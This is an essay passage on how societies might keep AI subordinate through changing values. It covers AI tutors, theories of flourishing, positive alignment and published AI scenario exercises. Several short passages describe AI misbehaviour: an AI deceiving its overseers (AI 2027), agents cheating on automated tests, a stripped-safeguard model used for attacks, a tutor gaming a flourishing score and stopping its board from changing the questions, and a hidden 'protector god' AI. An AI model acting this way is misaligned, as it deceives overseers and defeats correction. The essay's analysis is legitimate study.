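A government can cap compute only while enough voters think the cap's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The hopeful family of futures therefore starts from what people value. If people came to care more about health, friendship, character and useful work, and less about income and convenience, they would ask for different things from employers, schools, hospitals and software. Laws and products would change because politicians want their votes and companies want their money. Developers would build AI to serve these new goals. And because people would value doing some things themselves, they would keep the skills and positions that let them correct the machines.

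This chain has five links and can break at any of them. If each link had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The last link matters most for subordination, because AI could serve admirable ends in a society that had forgotten how to revise them.

The first three links have held before. From 1787, British campaigners persuaded much of the public that the slave trade was intolerable. People signed petitions and stopped buying West Indian sugar, and in 1807 Parliament banned the trade while it was still profitable. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing it cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. So a moral idea can defeat a rich industry. But this one took twenty years to end the trade and another quarter of a century to end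 slavery in most British colonies, and AI is changing much faster than that.

### Life after scarcity

Rising wealth might change people's ideas of a good life without any campaign. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of others. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but he expected people to meet their absolute needs and then turn to other things. Their "permanent problem" would be how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He thought a fifteen-hour week would satisfy those who still felt an urge to work, and that people would come to see the love of money for its own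 sake as a kind of illness.

Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Relative needs probably also play a part. A family that wants a house near the best school has to outbid other families, however rich they all become. Wealth alone has not changed people's ideas enough to start the chain.

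Keynes also put events in an order that would be dangerous with AI. He thought people would have to go on treating greed as useful for at least another hundred years, and could adopt better morals once it had made them rich. If developers build advanced AI during that interval, they will build it for an economy that still rewards greed, and the new morals might arrive after people had lost the power to act on them. The hopeful case therefore depends on ideas changing before developers build advanced AI.

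Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts even later. According to Bostrom's website, the book assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, so that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review describes two problems Bostrom sees in such a world. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but can still do worthwhile things, and Bostrom proposes that they develop a culture of leisure around art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, even self-improvement loses its point, because tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

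Bostrom suggests several ways to live with deep redundancy. According to The Independent, his examples include setting oneself challenges, as climbers do on Mount Everest, and making a gift by hand to express what a manufactured one could not. People could also love and appreciate good things without producing any. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz would disagree with this last suggestion, because he holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in his utopia, but notes that Bostrom does not defend that theory systematically against its rivals.

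These answers weaken the fear that a world without work would have to be empty, but they do not explain how people would stay in charge, because Bostrom assumes the machines are already safe. A hobby can preserve a skill, as chess has done since computers surpassed humans at it. Someone who studied public finance for pleasure could still find errors in the imagined ministry's hospital budget. But her knowledge would help only if the ministry gave her the figures and had to answer her.

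### Which jobs AI reaches

People would find it easier to give up work if machines took the jobs they dislike. This looked likely in 2013 but no longer does, according to an analysis of 417 occupations by O'Neill and colleagues. They used a survey of 2.7 million people by Payscale, a company that collects salary data. For each occupation, they averaged the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place, then compared this average with two estimates of how exposed the occupation was to automation.

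Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made the older estimate in 2013, when they judged how likely computers were to take over each occupation. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of its tasks that a language model with suitable software could help people do in half the time, without loss of quality. If S is the average from the survey and E is exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, the two fitted lines are

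S = 0.70 − 0.17E (2013 estimate) and S = 0.60 + 0.05E (2023 estimate).

With the older estimate, the predicted average falls from 70 per cent in jobs with no exposure to 53 per cent in fully exposed ones, and exposure accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation between occupations. With the newer estimate, the predicted average rises from 60 to 64 per cent, but exposure accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation. The old pattern has disappeared, and there is only weak evidence that it has reversed.

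Both comparisons use the same survey, from 2013 to 2015, so the result doesn't show whether people's feelings about their work have changed. The two exposure estimates also measure different things. A teacher who marks homework in half the time may have more time for her pupils and find her job more satisfying. But an employer who replaces a worker saves the same wage whether or not she enjoyed her work, and the analysis undermines the idea that automation will spare good jobs.

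O'Neill and colleagues want societies to decide deliberately which tasks AI should do. They would give it data entry and dangerous labour, and keep teaching, care, art and research for people. They also prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, which they fear would leave a "meaning vacuum". The guarantee would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring damaged land. But they do not think everyone needs a job to have a purpose. Many retired people find purpose in their families, communities and interests.

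### A school decides whether AI should teach

Teaching is one of the satisfying jobs that AI now affects. A supplier might offer a school system an AI tutor that raises exam results more than the average teacher does, at a third of the cost. Officials could let the tutor give every lesson while adults keep order, use it only for practice and marking, or refuse it. Their choice would depend partly on what they think a good life is.

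Many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they want. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which measures it by what people are really able to do and be. Aristotle thought that living well means using reason and good character, which nobody can do for someone else. Religious accounts often define the good life by relationships with God and other people. Post-growth economists think a good life requires enough of several things and that more is not always better.

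| Idea of a good life | What the school is for | What AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Giving families what they want | Teach everything, if families choose it |
| Capabilities | Leaving pupils able to do more with their lives | Teach whatever it teaches best, if pupils also learn to argue, cooperate and take part in politics |
| Aristotelian | Developing judgement and character through practice | Help with exercises, but not do pupils' thinking or replace the adults they learn from |
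| Catholic | Forming whole persons through relationships | Assist a teacher, but not replace one |
| Sufficiency | Bringing every pupil up to a good standard in several areas | Fill gaps, for instance where there is no physics teacher |

Some of these answers would change as AI improved. If the next tutor also taught pupils to argue and cooperate better than most teachers could, officials who cared only about capabilities would have less reason to limit it. Aristotelian officials would still have their reasons, because teaching is part of the teacher's good life as well as a service to pupils. But a strict refusal could be hard on a girl whose village has no physics teacher, and the sufficiency view handles her case best.

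In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) take a position close to the Aristotelian one. They work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and measure flourishing in six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The first five are good in themselves, while financial security is mainly a means to the others. They expect educational chatbots to become better than large online courses, but think pupils still need a human teacher to show them how knowledge fits into a life and give them practice in understanding someone else.

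That is partly a prediction, which schools could test by following pupils who had different amounts of human teaching. VanderWeele and Teubner also argue that many of AI's benefits are only means to a good life, while many of its threats affect parts of a good life itself. This seems right about a travel planner or a companion chatbot. It fits education less well. Many people value understanding physics for its own sake, so an AI tutor that helps a pupil understand it gives her something that is itself part of a good life.

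In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote that work exists for people, and not people for work. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (*Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026). The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) held that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship that AI cannot reproduce. The Catholic Church runs about 200,000 schools, so it could act on this idea without waiting for new laws.

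A school can keep its teachers and still lose control of what it teaches. If it employs them as mentors who know every pupil, while the AI chooses the curriculum, sets the exams and judges the results, many Aristotelians and Catholics might be satisfied, but nobody at the school could tell whether the AI was teaching the wrong things. To steer the AI, the school also needs people who can set an exam, teach the subject themselves and explain to parents why they overruled the AI. Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach comes closest to requiring this, because her list of central capabilities includes political control over one's environment.

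### Tools that people can put down

The philosopher and priest Ivan Illich would have thought that a school that could not stop using the tutor had already gone wrong. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) argued that large institutions tend to pass a first turning point, when they begin to deliver what they promise, and then a second, when they begin to defeat their own purpose and make people dependent. He dated medicine's first turning point to about 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. He put the second in the mid-1950s, when it became clear that medicine was causing new kinds of illness. Cars similarly helped people cover distances, until towns spread out so far that everyone needed one.

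Illich exaggerated the harm medicine did. People in rich countries live about ten years longer than they did in the mid-1950s, and doctors deserve part of the credit. But his second turning point describes well how success can lead to dependence, as it did in the imagined ministry.

Illich called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. Nobody needs a certificate to use it, nobody has to use it, and one person's use does not prevent another's. The telephone was his main example of an advanced technology that met this standard, because callers decide whom to ring and what to say. He also counted institutions as tools. An AI tutor in a public library might pass his test, but a school system built around the same tutor would fail, because every child would have to use it.

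O'Neill and colleagues apply Illich's idea to AI. They consider specialised systems convivial when people use them to solve particular problems, but not agents that make decisions on people's behalf. As an example of a safer path, they cite the proposal by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. But people can also become dependent on systems that don't make decisions for them, such as the imagined ministry's, which only made recommendations.

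Illich thought that some tools, including motorway networks and compulsory school systems, were destructive whoever owned them, so public ownership of compute would not have satisfied him. He wanted the public to set limits on tools through politics rather than leave the decision to experts. He accepted that a convivial society would still have trains, some schools and even television, as long as most people were not forced to live by them.

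Illich's chief example of such a reversal was China, which had trained about a million villagers as part-time health workers, known as barefoot doctors. He asked whether the scheme would survive pressure from the medical profession, but it ended mainly because most villages lost the funds that had paid for it after China broke up its collective farms around 1980. An institution reshaped around a new idea may not last once the economic arrangements that support it are gone.

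### Building support for flourishing into AI

Most people will meet these ideas, if at all, through the AI systems they already use. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that those systems should actively support flourishing. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current alignment work to psychology before about 2000, which focused on illness and learned much less about what makes a life go well. Similarly, developers have become good at teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, but a harmless model may still flatter its users or waste their time.

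Laukkonen and colleagues picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape. Hollows represent kinds of failure, such as manipulation or bias, and safety training raises hills that keep the model away from them. The wide plain between the hills represents behaviour that is neither harmful nor especially good. Positive alignment would add hollows on the far side of the plain, so that the model would settle into behaviour that helps people. They hope this would also prevent some failures, so that developers would not have to correct each one after it appeared.

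For example, a pupil who has said she wants to write better might show the tutor a weak essay. A tutor that had learned only to avoid harm could praise it without breaking any safety rule, while a positively aligned tutor would point out where her argument fails. The landscape is only an analogy, though, and developers would still need to know which behaviour helps her and how to train for it.

An AI that promoted a good life might also end up ruling people, however kindly. Laukkonen and colleagues take this danger seriously and distinguish guidance that users consent to from goals that others impose on them. For example, a pupil might ask an AI tutor to hold her to her own aim of writing better, or a company might decide what she should become and use the tutor to steer her towards it. They would also let people choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and they want many legitimate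 bodies to oversee AI instead of one company or government.

Consent works best for adults who can compare several assistants and change their minds. An eight-year-old can't meaningfully consent to twelve years of guidance, so her parents or school would have to decide for her. An adult's consent may also mean little if the company presents its own settings as the normal ones. Positive alignment therefore requires that users have a right to refuse and a real alternative, which a developer can't provide just by training a better model.

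People would also need to know whether AI was making their lives better. VanderWeele and Teubner propose using a questionnaire with two questions for each of their six areas, and they call for randomised trials of particular AI products. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further with a measure they call Return on Flourishing. In simplified form it is

(F₁ − F₀) / C,

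where F₁ is how well people are doing with the AI, F₀ is how well they would have been doing without it, and C is the cost, including risks and missed opportunities.

Suppose pupils' average score on a ten-point scale rises from 7.0 to 7.3 after the tutor arrives, while it rises from 7.0 to 7.2 in similar schools without one. The tutor's contribution is then only 0.1 points. Ruan and colleagues would combine questionnaires with records of what people do, and would not allow a gain in one area to hide a serious loss in another. If exam results rose while friendships collapsed, the tutor would fail however high its average score. This rule resembles the thresholds that O'Neill and colleagues take from the Doughnut.

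Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the measure in a field trial or settled how much weight each area should have. They want the public to help decide such matters and do not think the measure is ready to be used as an AI system's reward. Yet they also write that flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI, which is very different from measuring it. A school board that measures flourishing can decide to drop the tutor or change the questionnaire. A powerful tutor tasked with raising the score could learn to make pupils give cheerful answers and, as in Clark's argument about the veto, to keep the board from changing the questions.

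Societies also disagree about what flourishing is. VanderWeele and Teubner reply that people in almost all cultures value their six areas, and researchers have used their questionnaire in many countries. This shows some agreement about what flourishing includes, but gives little guidance on what people should do when the areas conflict. Families would disagree, for example, about whether a place at a good university is worth a lonelier childhood.

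Keeping AI subordinate requires agreement that people should choose their idea of a good life and be able to change it, but not agreement on which idea to choose. A Catholic school, a technical college and a village school could use the same AI tutor in three different ways. But a community may also use AI to impose its ideas on members who reject them, so local control does not protect a teenager who disagrees with her parents and her school. Local control also cannot settle decisions that a whole country has to make together, such as whether a weapon may fire without a person's approval.

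### Rivals who do not hold back

If one school keeps human teachers and a neighbouring school that replaces them gets better exam results, parents may move their children. Companies face similar pressure, and O'Neill and colleagues describe AI developers as locked in an arms race. On this view, competition removes anyone who acts on new ideas of a good life.

Some of this competition is for relative advantage, which a common rule can limit with little loss. Suppose a university admits the 1,000 applicants with the highest exam marks. If the AI tutor adds ten points to every applicant's mark, the same 1,000 people get in, but no family can safely refuse the tutor while others use it. A rule that limited AI teaching for everyone would protect the families who wanted to refuse. Pupils would still lose what they would have learned from the tutor, so the rule makes sense only if they gain something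 else that matters.

Domestic rules cannot stop a country that restricts AI from falling behind its rivals, but the country could restrict AI in only some kinds of work. If teaching and care are supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, a country could reserve them for people and still grow. The competitive pressure to use AI would be strongest in bottleneck work such as defence, where losing human judgement would also be most dangerous.

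Britain acted against the slave trade while its rivals continued it, then used treaties and its navy to make them stop. It could do this because it had the world's strongest navy. A country that held back on AI might lose the power it needed to get others to do the same. The precedent is therefore most encouraging if the leading countries change their ideas at about the same time.

### Ideas that AI helps to form

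AI may influence the ideas that are supposed to govern it, because AI companies can come close to holding a private conversation with every user every day. Slave traders had no such access to British voters. Illich noticed an earlier version of this problem in schools, hospitals and transport, where people come to demand what an institution can supply and soon cannot imagine doing without it.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, may already work this way. VanderWeele and Teubner cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. They fear that a companion with endless sympathy will make real friends seem disappointing. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that supports this concern. After three weeks, people with a more flattering chatbot were less satisfied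 with their face-to-face conversations, and more likely to return to the chatbot, than people with a less flattering one. If such effects last, users will judge friendship by a standard that favours the product.

An AI could also encourage people to spend time with one another. VanderWeele and Teubner want chatbots to send users back to family, friends and counsellors, and to ask users after a set time whether they would rather be doing something else. They admit that companies have little reason to do this while investors reward them for keeping users. They therefore want to stop the development of most or all companion chatbots and hold the makers legally responsible for damage to relationships.

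People also form their ideas in families, churches, unions and schools, so AI is not yet the only source of persuasion. This is a reason to legislate early, because a law on companion chatbots is easier to pass while most voters still remember making friends without them.

People may also come to feel that a life with less influence is a good one. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if people have shaped it to fit what is available to them. Jon Elster's best-known example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen worried that people in lasting poverty may report being content because they have learned to want little. After thirty years of AI teaching, parents who have never had a human teacher might sincerely prefer the tutor. The minister might say that the budget system has freed her to think about more important things, and a survey would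 record her and the parents as satisfied.

This is a serious problem for anyone who measures flourishing only by asking people how they feel. A better test is whether people have tried the alternative, could return to it, and would still approve if they understood how they came to their present view. The school system could teach for one term each year without the tutor. Families could then compare schooling with and without it, and the teachers would stay in practice. Exam results might suffer, and the system would have to pay for staff it did not need for the rest of the year.

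The test works in both directions. Someone who has done her own accounts for twenty years and gladly hands them to an AI has probably not deceived herself, and it would be arrogant to insist that she had. Post-growth ideas can also be adaptive. O'Neill and colleagues recommend that communities decide together how much is enough and limit their desires to that. A rich country might decide this freely, while a country whose economy had stopped growing for other reasons might only be adapting to its circumstances.

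### Choosing to hand over

A new idea of the good life might also give people a reason to let AI take over. If a good life consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, a wise machine may provide more of it than people could by governing themselves. A critical review of Bostrom's book in Arena Magazine calls it a fantasy that humans would rule a "solved" universe while keeping their old bodies and desires. The review argues that humans would want to change and that most of the inhabitants would be other kinds of mind, an outcome successionists would welcome.

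The argument therefore depends on which idea of a good life people adopt. They might stop caring about money and growth, rewrite their laws and build gentle, helpful machines, but still lose control because they had come to think a good life was only about comfort. People have a reason to keep control only if their idea of a good life includes making their own decisions and staying able to make them.

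## Scenario exercises and how to judge whether a future is plausible

People could lose the chance to make their own decisions even if they want to keep it. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, who controls it and whether governments are struggling with a crisis at the time. Each of these affects the others, so scenario writers combine them in one story to check whether it is consistent. The strategist Herman Kahn popularised this method in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation, where he used it to think about nuclear war. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell used scenarios to make the oil company's managers consider a sharp rise in oil prices, which came in 1973.

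### How planners build a scenario

Planners usually begin with a decision that someone has to make. They list what could affect it and pick the factors that are both important and uncertain. Two such factors with two outcomes each give four futures. To study whether AI stays subordinate, planners might ask whether a lasting economic or ecological crisis strains governments, and whether most voters want people to keep making the important decisions.

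| | Most voters want people to decide | Most voters mainly want comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting crisis | Governments rely on AI in emergencies, but voters make them take the decisions back | Governments hand over decisions in emergencies and never take them back |
| No lasting crisis | Laws reserve some decisions for people, at a cost the country can afford | People grow richer and lose influence without much noticing |

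Pessimists usually picture the top right cell, and optimists the bottom left. Filling in the whole table brings up two futures that are easy to forget: a crisis that strengthens people's wish to govern themselves, and a comfortable decline without any crisis.

Larger sets of factors need a more systematic method. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, combined expert consultation with morphological analysis. They also borrowed from scenarios by RAND, Shell and the United Nations' climate panel. In morphological analysis, planners give each factor several possible states and rule out contradictory combinations. Six factors with three states each give 729 combinations. If AI progress cannot stall while AI systems do most AI research, planners can remove 81 of them. They then choose a few of the remaining combinations that differ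 enough to be useful, and write each as a story.

### The price of detail

A consistent scenario can still be unlikely. If each of the five steps from new ideas of a good life to subordinate AI has an 80 per cent chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance that all five happen is about one in three. With ten such steps, it falls to about 11 per cent.

Steps in a story are rarely independent, though. Suppose rivalry between countries has an even chance of being fierce or mild. If it is fierce, each of five steps towards disempowerment has a 95 per cent chance, and if it is mild, each has 65 per cent. Every step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

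(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44.

If the steps always happened together, the chance would be 80 per cent. It would fall to zero if one step or another always failed. In their formula for the risk of extinction or disempowerment, Growiec and Prettner avoid part of this problem by making each probability depend on the earlier steps.

Detailed stories feel more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

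The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because one story that leads to it is improbable. If ten stories each had a 4 per cent chance and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen is 40 per cent. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the goals that its AI systems adopt. He adds that any specific guess about those goals would be unlikely to be right.

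Detail is still useful because it exposes problems that a summary can hide. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, points out that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once. For example, "Governments will slow AI down together" sounds simple, but someone writing out the scenario has to describe how inspectors would look for a secret data centre.

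### Futures that depend on what people value

The Global Scenario Group, an international team that the physicist Paul Raskin convened in 1995, published the essay *Great Transition* in 2002. *Great Transition* describes six futures in three pairs. In Conventional Worlds, societies either trust markets to solve their problems (Market Forces) or rely on government reform (Policy Reform). In Barbarization, authoritarian elites protect themselves from an impoverished majority (Fortress World), or institutions collapse (Breakdown). In Great Transitions, people adopt values of solidarity and ecological care, either in self-reliant local communities (Eco-communalism) or in a cooperative global civilisation (New Paradigm).

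In *Which Future Are We Living In?* (Great Transition Initiative, 2022), Raskin revisited the scenarios after twenty years. He thought Market Forces still dominated but had weakened. Policy Reform had grown stronger, though many of its international successes were largely rhetorical. He also thought Fortress World and Breakdown had become more plausible. The earlier essay had said a Great Transition would depend on a unified global movement for a just, democratic and ecological world, and that movement had not appeared.

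Raskin did not think the bad years had reduced the chance of a good outcome, because all six of his stories began with a downward spiral worse than the one that had happened. But if every future begins with a crisis, nobody can use a crisis to work out which future they are in. He also described both 2002 and 2022 as mixtures of all six, and almost any event would fit a mixture. GO-Science, the British government's science office, similarly says in *AI Scenarios 2030* that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios. Scenarios that can be mixed this way are useful for describing the present but don't provide a good test of a theory about it. The absence of the movement is more informative, because Raskin had said in advance that the movement would matter.

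Tariq Banuri, who also co-wrote the essay, expects the movement to grow. He notes that the world recovered from the last century's totalitarian ideologies, though only after more than two decades of terrible violence. But the rulers of a Fortress World with advanced AI might not need their citizens, whereas the governments that rebuilt democracy after 1945 did.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, chose two hopeful futures for its AI Pathways project in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios using expert interviews and rounds of feedback. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes both as plausible by 2035 and says they are neither predictions nor endorsements.

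In the first future, developers scale up tool AI instead of agentic AI, and people get many of the expected benefits of advanced AI without handing decisions over to it. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. That is weak evidence of wider support, since the organisers chose whom to interview. One reader replied that only one of 39 people in his survey of an online forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project answered that the interviewees mostly saw tool AI as a temporary stage that would leave open the option to build more general systems later.

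The weak point of the tool AI future is its beginning, because companies already profit from running agents and someone would have to persuade or force them to stop. If tool AI is meant to be a temporary stage, an institution would also need the power to decide when it ends, because otherwise the first company to return to agents would make that decision for everyone.

The second future follows d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Communities develop technology that protects them without depending on a central authority. For example, they run small electricity grids that earn money in normal times and can disconnect from the national grid when it fails. If the imaginary country with failing summers had built such grids, its grid operator would have been under less pressure to let an AI system choose which districts lost power. But here too, AI balances much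 of the energy system, so communities would still need people who could run it without AI.

A commenter on the launch post objected that batteries are far too expensive for several days' storage, and that farms using artificial light waste energy. The scenario also has a problem its authors call resilience inequality, in which only rich communities can afford several days of backup. In a long crisis, this could come to resemble Fortress World without anyone planning it.

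### Futures that depend on who controls AI

The physicist Max Tegmark listed twelve possible outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. The outcomes can be sorted by who is in charge.

- AI is in charge in six. It rules openly as a benevolent dictator, secretly as a protector god, or as a zookeeper of unhappy humans. As a gatekeeper it interferes only to prevent another superintelligence. As a conqueror it destroys humanity, and as a descendant it replaces humanity after a graceful farewell.
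- People and other minds share the world in two, through property rights in one and through common ownership and a guaranteed income in the other.
- People control a superintelligence in one, the "enslaved god", and the result depends on which people they are.
- Nobody builds superintelligence in three, because a surveillance state forbids it, because people return to a pre-technological way of life, or because humanity destroys itself first.

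A superintelligence is clearly subordinate only in the "enslaved god" outcome, and even there it may serve a small group. The protector god is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on surveys, because people would wrongly report that they governed themselves. It makes people happy, preserves their feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

The list is useful for checking whether someone has forgotten a possible outcome. It contains no probabilities, and Conn's summary includes almost no account of how each outcome would come about. Six of the twelve outcomes involve AI rule, but that does not mean AI rule has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

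*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five stories that Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. The stories differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor or many control it. Each story has two endings.

In Plateau, AI companies run out of good training data by 2026, their agents learn to cheat on automated tests, and investment dries up. The outcome then depends on one last enormous training run. If it disappoints, share prices crash, but people have time to adapt, and doctors learn to check AI recommendations against their own judgement. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model that anyone can download, and a research group removes its safeguards. Criminals then use it for automated attacks on shops, transport and local governments. People protest, but nobody can recall the model because it is already on thousands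 of computers.

In Big AI, assistants become indispensable while a few companies gain control of them. Crises caused by fake videos lead the United States to restrict openly available models, which suits investors who want to protect their profits. The scenario ends either with fast growth that leaves workers behind or with companies too powerful for governments to challenge. People could lose influence in this scenario even though AI still needs human supervision and never disobeys its owners.

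The Plateau scenario opens with AI stalling by late 2026, which did not happen. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that the public, AI researchers and even forecasters with excellent records had all expected slower progress. AI could still plateau later, and the scenario's advice about checking AI recommendations would be just as good then.

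The Centre for Future Generations also concludes that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That may be true, but Özcan and colleagues chose their scenarios partly to provoke thought, so leaving a future out does not show that it is improbable.

### A scenario with dates

Most scenario writers deny they are predicting anything, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted *AI 2027* to be accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The group wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments.

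In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, with a Chinese rival close behind. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story splits into two endings when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system is deceiving them. In one, a small committee keeps racing, and AI later kills humanity. In the other, the committee slows down and builds systems that obey it, which leaves it with enormous power. Most people lose their influence in both endings. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, sums up the two results as "extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

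*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted coding automation in January 2027, 21 months after its publication. At the slower pace, it would come after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), near the end of 2027.

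Some predictions did much better than others. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, and agents appeared roughly as described. In the story, AI reached 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. The overall figure depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 per cent by averaging over categories, but a mean of 75 per cent over individual predictions. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

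Their forecasts also changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for full coding automation moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. In August he gave an even chance that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected such systems in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

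The last change was mainly a response to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect had been under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. This is a good reason to take fast progress seriously and not to rely on any single date from the model.

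The story's political predictions have held up less well. In the story, China's government merges its AI projects by mid-2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought this had probably not happened, because they would have heard about it. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspected they had measured that attention badly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found the same pattern in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, in which most of the technical predictions came true but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

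This limits what we can learn about subordination from the record of *AI 2027*. The record supports the claim that AI could become extremely capable soon. But what happens to human influence depends on a committee, two governments and the public, and such forecasts have been least accurate about how actors like these behave.

### What the exercises leave out

| Exercise | Human influence | Role of crisis | Role of values | Turning point |
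|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Transition Initiative: six futures | People share it in the Great Transitions and lose it to elites in Fortress World | Begins every future | Decisive | Whether a global movement forms |
| Conn: Tegmark's outcomes | Ranges from control of a confined AI to extinction | Climate crisis contributes to self-destruction | Matter in a few, such as the return to a pre-technological life | Not specified for most |
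| Centre for Future Generations: Plateau and Big AI | People get time to adapt, or companies gain power | Market crash, cyberattacks and fake videos | Slight | A training run, or control of AI by a few companies |
| Foresight Institute: tool AI | People keep the decisions | Not needed | People prefer AI they can control | Developers choose tools over agents |
| Foresight Institute: d/acc | Communities share it, unequally | Power cuts and other shocks make local backup valuable | Democracy and resilience | Local systems become affordable |
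| Kokotajlo and colleagues: *AI 2027* | AI or a small group takes it | A race between two countries | Slight | A committee decides whether to slow down |

Few of these exercises combine advanced AI with ecological crisis. Raskin's 2022 essay covers climate change, war and authoritarian rule but mentions digital technology only in passing. In Tegmark's list, climate crisis helps humanity destroy itself before anyone builds superintelligence, so people never face both at once. In the better ending of Plateau, most analysts consider AI's electricity use a temporary problem. The d/acc future comes closest, but it describes outages as shocks to survive and doesn't cover what years of outages would do to a government.

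A crisis such as the failing grid can give a government reasons to depend on AI. A scenario writer who studied only the heatwaves or only the AI would miss this.

Changes in values get even less attention. In Plateau, people argue at dinner parties about whether automation improves life or just speeds up consumption, but their arguments affect nothing. *Great Transition* gives values the largest role, but Raskin still asked in 2022 how a movement could overcome mistrust between its parts and who would change the world. The British campaign against the slave trade used boycotts and petitions to Parliament. A future that depends on new values should include equally concrete means of change.

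### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that a path is possible if its assumptions hold, and where someone could still change direction, but not how likely the path is. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that even numerical forecasts of advanced AI are hard to check. Too few of the forecast dates have passed for anyone to know whether events that forecasters call 20 per cent likely happen a fifth of the time. The wording of a question can also move experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years.

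Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend treating forecasts of AI like military contingencies. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This approach is sensible, but it produces many grim scenarios, and their number is evidence of what planners worry about, just as the Foresight Institute's two pleasant scenarios are evidence of what it hopes for.

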